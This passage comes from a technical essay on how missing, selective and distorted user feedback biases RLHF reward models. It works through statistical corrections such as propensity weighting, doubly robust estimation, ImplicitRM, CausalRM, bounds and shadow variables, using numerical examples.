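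The roles do not settle every dispute. The extension model keeps responsibility clearly with the company, and some people will value that more than giving the public a say. Coyne also leaves open how to weigh different kinds of judgement when they conflict, suggesting only that the same three models apply to that question.

### Preferences constructed on the spot

Even when the target population is clear, some people in it may have no preference to record. The National Research Council gives the example of an AIDS trial that tracks patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. A patient who moves to another city still has a CD4 count, so it makes sense to call it missing. If a patient has died, it is much less clear that there is a value to estimate. The orchid user, who was dissatisfied and closed the window, had a preference that went unrecorded, like the count of the patient who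 moved. A user who skimmed two nearly identical answers and felt nothing about either may have had no preference to estimate.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that even people who give ratings often lack a settled preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Some answers are *non-attitudes*, given by people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative. Others are *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

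Their evidence includes 44 cases from the PRISM data in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases because the scores diverged, so the proportions do not show how many ratings are unstable overall.

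In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Where the researchers judged two prompts equivalent, one in six pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, based on repeated samples of five annotators, they list 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out the inconsistent half reversed the majority view for about 11% of prompts.

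This result is weaker evidence of missing preferences than the repeated ratings are, because it is based on a different measure of consistency. The measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives 0 to a request for safety advice about self-harm and 100 to a request for methods would look inconsistent, although both scores may reflect a settled view. The more consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Filtering out the less consistent annotators may have removed noise, but it may also have removed more permissive views, which would make the data missing not at random (MNAR). The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

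If many people who answer have no settled preference, the same is probably true of many who stay silent. Filling in their missing ratings with estimates (*imputation*) would then create opinions that nobody held. Kroh (2004) makes this objection to standard imputation in surveys in *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses*. If a question does not apply to someone, "don't know" is a correct answer, and imputation replaces it with a guess about a situation that person was never in.

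People who don't answer a question may still have an opinion. The political scientist Berinsky analysed American survey data from 1992 and found that some opponents of school integration probably answered "don't know" to hide their view because it was socially unacceptable. Polls therefore overstated support for government efforts to integrate schools. Similarly, a missing rating in a log could mean that the user had no preference, or that they had one and didn't record it.

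### What users would say if asked

A statistician can reply by defining the missing value as the answer the user would give if the company asked in a specified way, for example with a two-button box shown straight after the response. That answer is well defined even for someone who would make up their mind only on seeing the box. If the answer would vary between occasions, the value can be a probability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. In their view, someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defensibly train on it. They object to extending the idea to people with no preference at all, or to choices that depend on wording or on which response comes first.

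The reply preserves the framework, but it makes the true figure depend on the question. Suppose that of 1,000 silent users, 300 liked the answer, 200 disliked it and 500 have no view. If the box has only two buttons and 70% of the undecided click thumbs-up out of politeness, satisfaction is 65%. If the box also has a "no opinion" button and everyone uses it honestly, satisfaction is 30%, or 60% among those with a view. The results for both versions of the box accurately describe how people would respond, so the company has to decide which question matters, and collecting more data would not settle that.

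In the Slovenian survey described earlier, the plebiscite settled whose preferences mattered and whether the unrecorded ones existed, because everyone who had answered "don't know" would either vote or abstain, and the rules counted an abstention as a no. Chatbot companies have no equivalent vote, so they have to decide for themselves what question their feedback data should answer.

Another drawback of defining the target by a particular question is that the volunteered feedback a company already has becomes an imperfect substitute for answers to that question, even for the people who gave the feedback. The missing-data framework assumes that when R = 1, the log contains the value of interest. But a user who spontaneously sends a heart at the end of a pleasant chat has not answered the company's question, and might have answered it differently.

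The definition also becomes more speculative as people get further from the product. The analyst only has to imagine asking one extra question of someone who read the answer and said nothing, but for someone who has never used a chatbot, the analyst must also imagine how they would have come to use one and what they would have asked it.

In Coyne's terms, hypothetical answers can be evidence of what a population thinks. It is harder to see how they could have authority, since a legislature does not count the votes absent members would have cast.

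### Judgements that are recorded but distorted

A dataset can also be wrong even if it includes a judgement from everyone. If a person has a preference but the dataset records a different one, the problem is *measurement error*, which methods for missing data do not fix.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a possible case. Paid annotators who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for hours, might start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. Let p₀ be the probability that an annotator would normally prefer the comforting response, f the fraction of judgements made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that probability. The recorded share is then

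p₀ + f · δ

If opinion is evenly split, a fifth of the judgements come from strained annotators, and strain makes an annotator 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response wins 53% of the time. A reward model would score it 0.12 higher than the alternative, though the scores should be equal. With a KL penalty τ of 0.2, training would multiply the odds of the comforting response by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

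Every annotator in this example answered every comparison, so no judgement is missing. Every response propensity is therefore 1, and weighting the records by their propensities would leave the 53% unchanged. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not reduce the error either. It would also add less precision than hiring the same number of independent annotators, because colleagues who share a workplace tend to err together. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much precision as about 48 independent ones.

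Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence that it happens in preference data. The strain has been documented mainly in content moderation and safety labelling, which often use similar contractors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that annotators' preference for unconditionally validating responses will grow with their exposure to disturbing content, but only companies that hold records on individual annotators can test this.

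With such records, a company could identify and discard judgements from strained annotators, which would turn measurement error into missing data. The remaining judgements would be unbiased if strained and unstrained annotators had the same underlying preferences, but biased if, for example, the most sensitive annotators were the ones who became distressed.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each might repeat their own scores if asked again, and so pass a consistency test. Discarding the judgements of annotators who hold one of these interpretations would not help until the developer had decided which meaning it intended.

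## Correcting the bias with the recorded data

Once a developer has decided whose judgements a dataset should represent, they can correct it without collecting more data by giving some recorded judgements more weight or by predicting the missing ones. Researchers have used both of these standard methods in recommender systems for years, and two papers applied them to reward models in 2026. Every version of either method needs some knowledge of the missingness mechanism, and how well it works depends mostly on where that knowledge comes from.

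### Inverse propensity weighting

If one user in twenty leaves a rating, each rating can stand for twenty users. *Inverse propensity weighting* extends this idea to users with different habits by dividing each recorded judgement Y_i by the response propensity p_i of the user who left it:

estimate = (1/N) Σ R_i · Y_i / p_i

The sum runs over all N users, but those who left no rating have R_i = 0, so they add nothing. R_i equals 1 with probability p_i, so its average value is p_i, which cancels the p_i in the denominator. Over repeated samples, the estimate therefore averages to the true mean of all N judgements. To train a model this way, a developer multiplies the loss on each record by 1/p_i.

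In the earlier example of a thousand people reading the same answer, 30% of the 200 heavy users rated it, compared with 5% of the 800 light users. Each heavy user's rating gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and each light user's rating gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The 48 positive ratings from heavy users then represent 160 satisfied people, and the 20 from light users represent 400. The total is 560 out of 1,000, or 56%, which matches the true rate, while the raw figure was 68%.

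Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. Survey researchers measure this loss with the ratio (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each record. The ratio is 60 here, so the hundred weighted ratings are about as informative as 60 equally weighted ones.

Tiny propensities make the problem much worse. Suppose another 1,000 people use the assistant through a car dashboard, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving a rating. On average one of them does, and each rating gets a weight of 1,000. But 37% of the time nobody in the group rates, so the group's total weight is zero, and 26% of the time two or more people do, so its total weight is at least 2,000. In general, R/p has a variance of (1 − p)/p, which is 19 for a propensity of 5% and 999 for one of 0.1%. Small mistakes in estimating p also matter more. An analyst who estimates the dashboard users' propensity at 0.05% instead of 0.1% doubles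 their influence.

Analysts can limit the effect of very large weights by capping them, or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) note in *Recommendations as Treatments* that dividing by the sum often reduces the variance but introduces a small bias. Their error bound also suggests that overestimating small propensities can help. Neither capping the weights nor dividing by their sum helps with people who never leave a record.

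### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a prediction m_i of every user's judgement, then uses the weighted records to correct the predictions:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ m_i + R_i · (Y_i − m_i) / p_i ]

*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the version of the estimator for training a model, in which prediction errors replace the judgements. This estimator is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate.

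Take the 800 light users, half of whom are satisfied. They leave 20 positive and 20 negative ratings. Suppose the developer wrongly predicts that each of them is satisfied with probability 70%, which implies 560 satisfied users. Each positive rating exceeds the prediction by 0.3 and each negative one falls short by 0.7, so the 40 differences add up to −8. Multiplying by the correct weight of 20 gives −160, which brings the estimate down to 400 users, or 50%. The table shows what happens with other mistakes:

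| Predicted satisfaction | Assumed propensity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (wrong) | 5% (right) | 50% |
| 50% (right) | 10% (wrong) | 50% |
| 70% (wrong) | 10% (wrong) | 60% |

This protection disappears when opinion affects who responds and the developer learns both models from the log. In the variant where 7% of satisfied light users rate but only 3% of dissatisfied ones do, 28 of the 40 ratings are positive. From the log, the developer would estimate a satisfaction rate of 70% and a propensity of 5%. The differences add up to zero, so the estimate stays at 70% although the true rate is still 50%. Neither model can correct the other because both are wrong for the same reason.

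Weighting would work here if the developer used a separate propensity for each opinion. The 28 positive ratings would then represent 28/0.07 = 400 people, and the 12 negative ratings would represent 12/0.03 = 400. The weighting formula can therefore correct MNAR data, but the developer cannot determine the 7% and 3% from the log alone.

### Correcting music and film ratings

For the LaunchCast radio ratings, Marlin and colleagues built a model in which the listener's opinion affects whether the database contains a rating. One part of the model sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes and gives each group a probability β_v of awarding v stars to a given song. The other part is a missingness mechanism with only five parameters, μ₁ to μ₅, where μ_v is the chance that the database contains a rating from a listener whose opinion is v stars. A recorded four-star rating contributes β₄ · μ₄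 to the likelihood, while a missing rating contributes

Σ β_v · (1 − μ_v)

Five-star opinions were by far the most likely to be recorded, so each missing rating is weak evidence that the listener would not have given five stars.

The researchers trained the model on about 218,000 ratings of songs that 10,000 listeners had chosen to rate, and tested it on 50,000 ratings of randomly drawn songs. A standard model that ignored the missing-data mechanism was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. Modeling the mechanism reduced the error to 0.71 stars. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to the self-chosen ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs, so a developer who looked only at the recorded ratings would have preferred the worse model.

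The five parameters came from 400 other participants who had rated randomly drawn songs. Marlin and colleagues also tried learning the parameters from the self-chosen ratings, with the 400 participants' values as a prior belief. This version still beat the standard model but fell well short of 0.71, apparently because it tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as two-star opinions. The prior belief may have had so little influence because they gave it as much weight as 100,000 observations, while the training data covered ten million pairs of listeners and songs.

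Schnabel and colleagues used propensity weights instead. They first showed that a developer who compares two systems on unweighted records can choose the worse one. They filled in the gaps in a film dataset so that they knew every rating, then hid about 95% of the ratings, with low ones more likely to be hidden. One system mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The first system had a larger true average error, at 0.102 stars compared with 0.026. On the recorded ratings, its error was much smaller, at 0.011 compared with 0.173, because few of the one-star ratings it got wrong were left. Weighting by the known propensities recovered the true errors of both systems.

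On real data they had to estimate the propensities, which they did in two ways:

| Data | Source of the propensities | Squared error without weights | Squared error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaunchCast songs | A small random sample of ratings | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats in a mock online shop | Characteristics of shoppers and coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

For the songs, they applied Bayes' rule:

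P(recorded | v stars) = P(v stars | recorded) · P(recorded) / P(v stars)

Both terms in the numerator can be computed from the log. The denominator is the share of all opinions, recorded or not, that are worth v stars. It was estimated from about 2,700 ratings, 5% of those given to randomly drawn songs. In simulations, the weighted estimates were never worse than the unweighted ones, even when the random sample was very small.

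For the coats, the researchers asked 290 paid workers to pick one to buy, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They predicted which coats each worker would rate from facts such as the worker's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. This method requires no random ratings for training, but it assumes that the data are MAR given those facts. It reduced the error by 9%, compared with 48% for the songs. The datasets differ in many other ways, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the two methods. In both papers, however, the largest gains on LaunchCast depended on a few ratings that listeners had not chosen to give.

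### ImplicitRM

A log of copied answers is harder to correct because it contains no negative judgements at all. Wang and colleagues developed a method called ImplicitRM for such logs. It divides cases into four groups, only one of which leaves a trace:

| Group | Likes the answer | Disposed to act | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
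| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

Two small neural networks attached to the same language model take the prompt and response as input. One, which becomes the reward model, estimates the probability y that a user likes the response. The other estimates the probability t that a user is disposed to act. The method assumes that, for a given prompt and response, liking the response is independent of being disposed to act, so the probability that the user copies the response is y · t.

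Training alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied response is to belong to each of the three silent groups. Suppose y is 60% and t is 30% for a response. The chance of a copy is then 18%, and the chance of no copy is 82%. If the user did not copy the response, the probability that they liked it but were not disposed to act is 0.6 × 0.7/0.82, or 51%. The probability that they disliked it but were disposed to act is 15%, and the probability that they disliked it and were not disposed to act is 34%.

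The second step adjusts both networks towards these probabilities. For the uncopied response, the preference network's target is a 51% probability that the user liked it, whereas a naive method would count it as disliked. The action network's target is a 15% probability that the user was active. The networks' new estimates are then used to recompute the group probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

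Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of scored responses. They hid most of the information in the scores to imitate a log of copies, trained reward models on what remained, and compared the models' predictions with the original labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the labels that each method explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
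|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no copy means dislike) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Simple propensity weighting did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer. The weighting methods also treated uncopied responses as disliked, and reweighting does not correct a wrong label. The strongest competitors came from work on noisy labels and from *positive-unlabeled learning*, which uses data with some known positives and no known negatives. ImplicitRM beat them by only 0.03 to 0.05.

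The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two assistants. When the larger assistant was trained with ImplicitRM, another language model judged 93% of the assistant's responses to a set of harmful requests safe, compared with 84% when it was trained with the naive reward model.

### One copy rate, two unknowns

If 18% of users copy a response, it might have pleased 60% of users, 30% of whom copied it, or 30% of users, 60% of whom copied it. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) call separating two such rates "clearly impossible in general" in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, because the data determine only their product.

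ImplicitRM's alternating update can't separate them either, because it leaves any pair of estimates unchanged if their product matches the 18% copy rate. If the preference estimate starts at 60% and the other at 30%, the 18% of cases with a copy count as fully liked and the other 82% count as 51% liked. The new preference estimate is then 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.51 = 60%, the same as before. If the starting values are swapped, the uncopied cases count as 15% liked, and the preference estimate stays at 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.15 = 30%.

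Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof is sound, but the method calculates those probabilities from y and t, so the theorem assumes that training has already found the right answer.

Further restrictions can make it possible to separate preference from propensity. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if both are logistic functions of the observed features, the data determine the two functions but not which is which. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, tell them apart by assuming that the preference function has the larger coefficients, which means roughly that the features affect liking more than labelling. For copied answers the opposite is quite plausible. Whether a response contains code may affect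 copying far more than satisfaction, in which case the method would return the tendency to copy as the preference function.

The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) lists other assumptions for the simpler case where every positive has the same chance of a label. One is that some recognisable kind of case is always positive. For example, if every user liked correct unit conversions and copied 20% of them, the propensity would be 20%. A company could then apply that figure to other responses, such as poems, but only if users copied the ones they liked at the same rate.

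ImplicitRM imposes none of these restrictions. Its two networks have the same design, and the model would fit the log equally well if their roles were swapped. The preference network still recovered the hidden labels in the experiments, perhaps partly because of how the simulated users behaved.

### How the simulated users behaved

To create the logs, Wang and colleagues split each dataset's scores at the median, so that every response was either liked or disliked. They then marked a fixed share of the liked responses, chosen at random, as copied. Every liked response had the same chance of being copied, whether it was a useful fact or casual conversation. The test therefore left out the differences in propensity that motivated the method, at least among liked responses.

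When propensities are equal, even the naive method ranks responses correctly if it has enough data. The test therefore mainly measured how well each method recovered the right level from limited data, which is useful but easier than correcting a distorted ranking.

Wang and colleagues also ran ImplicitRM with the action network frozen. R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65, which they took as evidence that propensities differ between responses. But the frozen network's propensities may be too high or too low overall, which would lower performance even if every response had the same true propensity.

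The safety results also assume that users copy only the safer answers, because the simulation based copying on the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, which describe how harmful a response is. A real user who asks a chatbot for malware and gets it is likely to copy it. A reward model trained on real copying data could therefore learn to favour harmful answers, even with a perfect correction for missing feedback.

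Each response also had one true label, as if everyone who read it agreed. The test therefore could not include cases where satisfied and dissatisfied readers of the same response react at different rates.

### CausalRM

Explicit feedback contains negative judgements, but some of the clicks are mistakes. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines propensity weighting with a correction for these errors. The correction replaces the usual loss with one that, averaged over the possible errors, equals the loss error-free feedback would give.

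Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CausalRM, derive a loss of this kind for recommender systems. Let a be the share of satisfied users who record disapproval by mistake and b the share of dissatisfied users who record approval, perhaps out of politeness. Write ℓ(1) for the model's loss if the user is truly satisfied and ℓ(0) for its loss if not. The corrected losses are

for recorded approval: [(1 − b) · ℓ(1) − a · ℓ(0)] / (1 − a − b)

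for recorded disapproval: [(1 − a) · ℓ(0) − b · ℓ(1)] / (1 − a − b)

With a = 10% and b = 20%, a satisfied user records approval 90% of the time and disapproval 10% of the time. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions gives exactly ℓ(1), and the same calculation for a dissatisfied user gives ℓ(0). If everyone clicked, a response that satisfies 30% of users would get 0.2 + 0.7 × 30% = 41% approval, and the correction turns the 41% back into 30%.

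The developer still has to find a and b. Li and colleagues assume that the data include at least one case that is certain to be truly positive and one that is certain to be truly negative, which they consider easy to satisfy among thousands of ratings. Any approval of the truly negative case is a mistake, so the lowest approval rate in the data equals b. But if even the worst response pleases 10% of users, its approval rate will be 27%, and the developer will overestimate b by seven points. The calculation also assumes that politeness affects all responses equally.

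In the other half of the method, Wang, Pan and colleagues weight each record by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. They report average errors of 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and safety gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two benchmarks. The three datasets contain scores but no clicks, so the researchers had to construct the missing feedback, as in the ImplicitRM tests.

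They motivate the weights by pointing out that users give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. If everyone feels the same way about a response, its propensity captures this. If people disagree, it does not, as the earlier plain and warm answers illustrate. The plain answer satisfied 70% of users and the warm one 60%, but satisfied users clicked four times as often on the warm one:

| | Plain answer | Warm answer |
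|---|---|---|
| Recorded approval | 54% | 75% |
| Approval after weighting by the response's propensity | 54% | 75% |
| Approval after weighting by response and opinion | 70% | 60% |

Of the users, 0.65% rated the plain answer and 1.6% rated the warm one. Dividing each answer's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts by the share of users who rated it scales both counts equally, so the approval rates don't change and the warm answer still has the higher one.

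Weights of this kind can still improve a reward model. Without them, a model that can't fit every response will fit those that attract the most feedback at the expense of the others. The weights make all responses count equally in training, which may account for some of CausalRM's gains. They address the uneven amount of feedback across responses, but the feedback on each response still comes from an unrepresentative set of users.

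### Users missing from the models

Neither ImplicitRM nor CausalRM has a variable for the user. Each estimates how likely a response is to get feedback, averaged over all the users who might receive that response, even though some users give far more feedback than others.

Suppose 20% of users are heavy users. Of these, 20% like a response, and half of those who like it copy it. Of the remaining users, 60% like the response, but only 5% of those copy it. Overall, 52% of users like the response and 4.4% copy it. The average disposition to act is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. Even if ImplicitRM learned this figure exactly, it would estimate that 4.4/14, or 31%, of users like the response. Its assumption that liking a response is unrelated to the disposition to act holds within each group but fails when the groups are combined, because heavy users are less likely to like the response and more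 likely to copy it if they do.

Recommender researchers have included users in such models. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering*, let the chance of a rating depend on its value, the item and the user:

P(recorded | v stars) = σ(δ_v + user term + item term)

A large user term describes someone who rates nearly everything, and a large item term describes a film that nearly everyone rates. A company that keeps user identifiers could adapt this approach to chatbots. The company would still have to learn δ_v, the effect of opinion itself, and the LaunchCast experiment suggests that this estimate can be badly wrong without random ratings. Ling and colleagues include a setting that can reduce the missingness model's influence, down to zero, when that model is inaccurate.

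### Weighting and capping users

A simpler approach keeps the same reward model and changes how much each user contributes to its training. In the earlier example, 800 light users preferred response A 60% of the time and left one record each, while 200 heavy users preferred it 20% of the time and left ten each. Multiplying the loss on each heavy user's records by one tenth gives every user the same total weight. The share favouring A rises from 31% to the true 52%, without discarding any records.

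Capping the number of records per user is cruder. A cap of three leaves 800 records from light users and 600 from heavy users, and 43% of these 1,400 records favour A. Only a cap of one reaches 52%, and it discards 1,800 of the 2,800 records. But a cap does limit the harm from a single prolific account, and it requires no knowledge of the population.

Weighting by group can also correct for people who use the product but rarely leave a record. If a fifth of the target population is over 65 but only a twentieth of the records come from that age group, each of those records gets four times its usual weight. The developer needs to know every user's group and the size of each group in the target population. Adding more characteristics makes the assumption behind the weights more plausible but soon leaves too few records in each group. Five age bands, twenty countries, two devices and three levels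 of use make 600 groups, so 10,000 ratings would average about 17 per group, and many groups would be empty.

None of these adjustments corrects selection on opinion within a group or within one person's history. If all users like half the answers they get but are five times as likely to rate an answer they like as one they don't, about 83% of the ratings will be positive even after capping or reweighting, because every user's record is skewed in the same way.

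Users' tastes can also affect which model they use. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Weighting by age or country would not make that reader's ratings comparable with those of another model's users, because the log does not record a taste for concision. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a developer can recover each model's average value by randomly assigning models to users in a small experiment and rerunning the models on stored prompts. The large log then serves only to make the estimates more precise, and none of the six methods they tried for combining or separating the log and the experimental data was best in every setting. The proof assumes that the experiment records an outcome for each response, which fails if participants can skip the rating.

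## Collecting the missing preferences

The best corrections for the LaunchCast radio ratings relied on a few ratings that listeners had not chosen to give. A chatbot company can collect similar judgements by asking randomly chosen users, which helps even if the company assumes nothing about the people who don't answer.

### Worst-case bounds

In the earlier example of a company with buttons for approval and disapproval, users reacted to 1,000 of a million responses, and 667 of the reactions were positive. If every silent user was dissatisfied, the true satisfaction rate would be 0.07%. If every silent user was satisfied, it would be 99.97%. In general, when a fraction f of judgements reaches the log and a share p of those are positive, the true rate lies between

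f · p and f · p + (1 − f)

These are *worst-case bounds*. The distance between them is 1 − f, the fraction of judgements that are missing, so when a log contains only 0.1% of the judgements, the bounds exclude almost no possible values.

Suppose the company picks 1,000 users at random and asks each of them about one response. If 60% answer and 55% of those are satisfied, the true satisfaction rate lies between 33% and 73%, apart from a sampling error of about 3 points at each end. The company learns far more from these 600 answers than from 1,000 volunteered reactions. Because it chose whom to ask at random, any data defect correlation among the people it asked can come only from who answered, and it knows how many did not.

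Asking 100,000 people would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but with the same response rate the bounds would still be 33% and 73%. Using bounds also makes it harder to establish which of two responses most people prefer. If 60% of people vote, response A must win more than 83% of the votes before the company can be sure that most people prefer it. If 90% vote, 56% is enough.

### Following up the people who stay silent

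The company can narrow the bounds by following up with some of the 400 people who did not answer. Suppose it picks 100 of them at random and tries much harder to reach them, perhaps by telephone. Eighty reply, and 32 of them are satisfied. Satisfaction among the 400 then lies between 32% and 52%, and satisfaction among everyone lies between 46% and 54%. The sampling error is now about 5 points at each end, because 100 people represent 400.

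Survey statisticians call this *double sampling*. It is a form of propensity weighting in which the company sets the propensity itself. The company picked one silent user in four, so each user it picked counts as four. If it had spent the same money on additional ordinary invitations, the bounds would still have been 40 points apart.

The remaining 20 people may be the most unusual. A chatbot company also has to worry about delay. A user who gets a call the next day may have forgotten the chatbot's answer, or may have discovered that it was wrong and so judge it differently than they would have on the spot. Showing users the conversation again helps them remember the answer but doesn't remove the effect of what they have since learned.

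### Paying people to answer

Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring*, consider studies that randomly vary the encouragement to respond. They cite a survey in Baltimore that randomly assigned people to a human interviewer or an automated telephone system, which raised response rates to questions about drug use and risky sex. They note that incentives can encourage people to respond but usually cannot guarantee it.

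If a company offers payment to a random half of the people it asks, it also learns something about the direction of the bias. Suppose the 1,000 people in the survey above were offered a small payment, and another 1,000 were not:

| | Answered | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Payment | 600 | 330 | 270 |
| Difference | 400 | 170 | 230 |

The two groups have the same true satisfaction rate, apart from chance. If payment only adds respondents, 43% of the 400 people who answered because of it were satisfied, compared with 80% of those who would have answered anyway. The company would know that satisfied users volunteer more readily, which it could not learn from the unpaid answers alone. If the 400 people who refused even with payment resemble the 400 it persuaded, overall satisfaction is 50%.

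That last step is an extrapolation, and the calculation before it assumes that payment neither changes what people say nor discourages anyone from responding. The first assumption may fail if grateful users give kinder feedback. Chen and colleagues allow for incentives that discourage some people, but the difference between the two rows would then no longer describe a definite group of people.

### Varying the assumption about silent users

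When a company can't reach the silent users, it can still calculate how different they would have to be to change its conclusion. This is *sensitivity analysis*. One version fixes the ratio k between the odds of satisfaction among silent users and the odds among those who answered, then repeats the calculation for several values of k. The table does this for the volunteered reactions and for the survey with a 60% response rate:

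| k | Volunteered reactions | Random survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 33% | 42% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 48% |
| 1 (missing at random) | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 89% | 66% |

For the volunteered reactions, k = 1/2 means that satisfied users are twice as likely to react as dissatisfied ones. The survey estimates vary much less because most of the people asked had already answered. Even so, k must be above about 0.6 for the survey to support the claim that most users are satisfied. In the payment example, the odds for people who answered only when paid were less than a fifth of the odds for people who answered unpaid, so a company with that result should take low values of k seriously.

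For a reward model, the earlier log-odds formula gives the critical value. If the model scores response A higher than response B by 0.5, selective voting could explain the whole difference only if people who prefer A are at least e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely to vote as people who prefer B.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, applies a bound of this size to loans. A German bank observed repayment only for the applicants it had accepted, and its records of existing customers seemed to show nine significant links between applicants' characteristics and repayment. Bücker assumed that, among applicants with identical records, the bank was at most 1.65 times as likely to accept good risks as bad ones. Under that assumption, five of the nine links kept their estimated direction, but after allowing for sampling error, only the link between the lowest credit rating class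 and repayment did.

The analyst still has to defend a range for k, and the recorded data do not supply one. But reporting results across that range, instead of a single corrected figure, lets readers who prefer a different k see the result it gives.

### Shadow variables

Under some conditions, a company can estimate how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating without collecting any new answers. To do this, it needs a *shadow variable* that it observes for every response and that is related to satisfaction but has no effect of its own on whether the user leaves a rating.

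*Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Every child had a report from a parent, but some teachers did not report on their pupils, possibly because of what they thought of the child. The parent's view is probably related to the teacher's, but it is unlikely to affect whether the teacher fills in the form once the teacher's own view is taken into account.

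For a chatbot, suppose an automatic check examines 20,000 responses for errors and passes half of them. Users never see the result.

| | Responses | Approvals | Disapprovals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10,000 | 160 | 20 | 89% |
| Failed | 10,000 | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| All | 20,000 | 240 | 80 | 75% |

The usual adjustment for the check averages 89% and 57%, which gives 73%. This estimate is correct if, among responses with the same check result, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click.

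The shadow-variable method makes a different assumption. It allows satisfied users to click with probability π₁ and dissatisfied users with probability π₀, but requires each probability to be the same for passed and failed responses. Dividing the approvals by π₁ then gives the number of satisfied users, and dividing the disapprovals by π₀ gives the number of dissatisfied ones. In each row, the two must add up to 10,000:

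160/π₁ + 20/π₀ = 10,000

80/π₁ + 60/π₀ = 10,000

Subtracting the second equation from three times the first gives 400/π₁ = 20,000, so π₁ is 2%. Substituting this into either equation gives π₀ = 1%. The 240 approvals therefore represent 12,000 satisfied users, and true satisfaction is 60%. With only 320 clicks, the standard error is about 6 points.

Without the check, there would be only one equation, 240/π₁ + 80/π₀ = 20,000, and many pairs of propensities satisfy it. The check adds a second equation because it divides the responses into groups with different satisfaction rates but, by assumption, the same clicking habits. Miao and colleagues state the general result that when a judgement and a shadow variable each take two values, the data determine the full joint distribution.

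A check with two values is not always enough. If users can be delighted, content or dissatisfied, and each group clicks at its own rate, there are three unknown propensities but only two equations, so the check would need at least three grades. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, note that a two-valued shadow variable is also insufficient when the judgement is continuous. They suggest looking for a proxy or a mismeasured version of the missing judgement. A language model's guess at whether each user was satisfied would be one candidate, provided the company had it for every response.

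### How the exclusion assumption can fail

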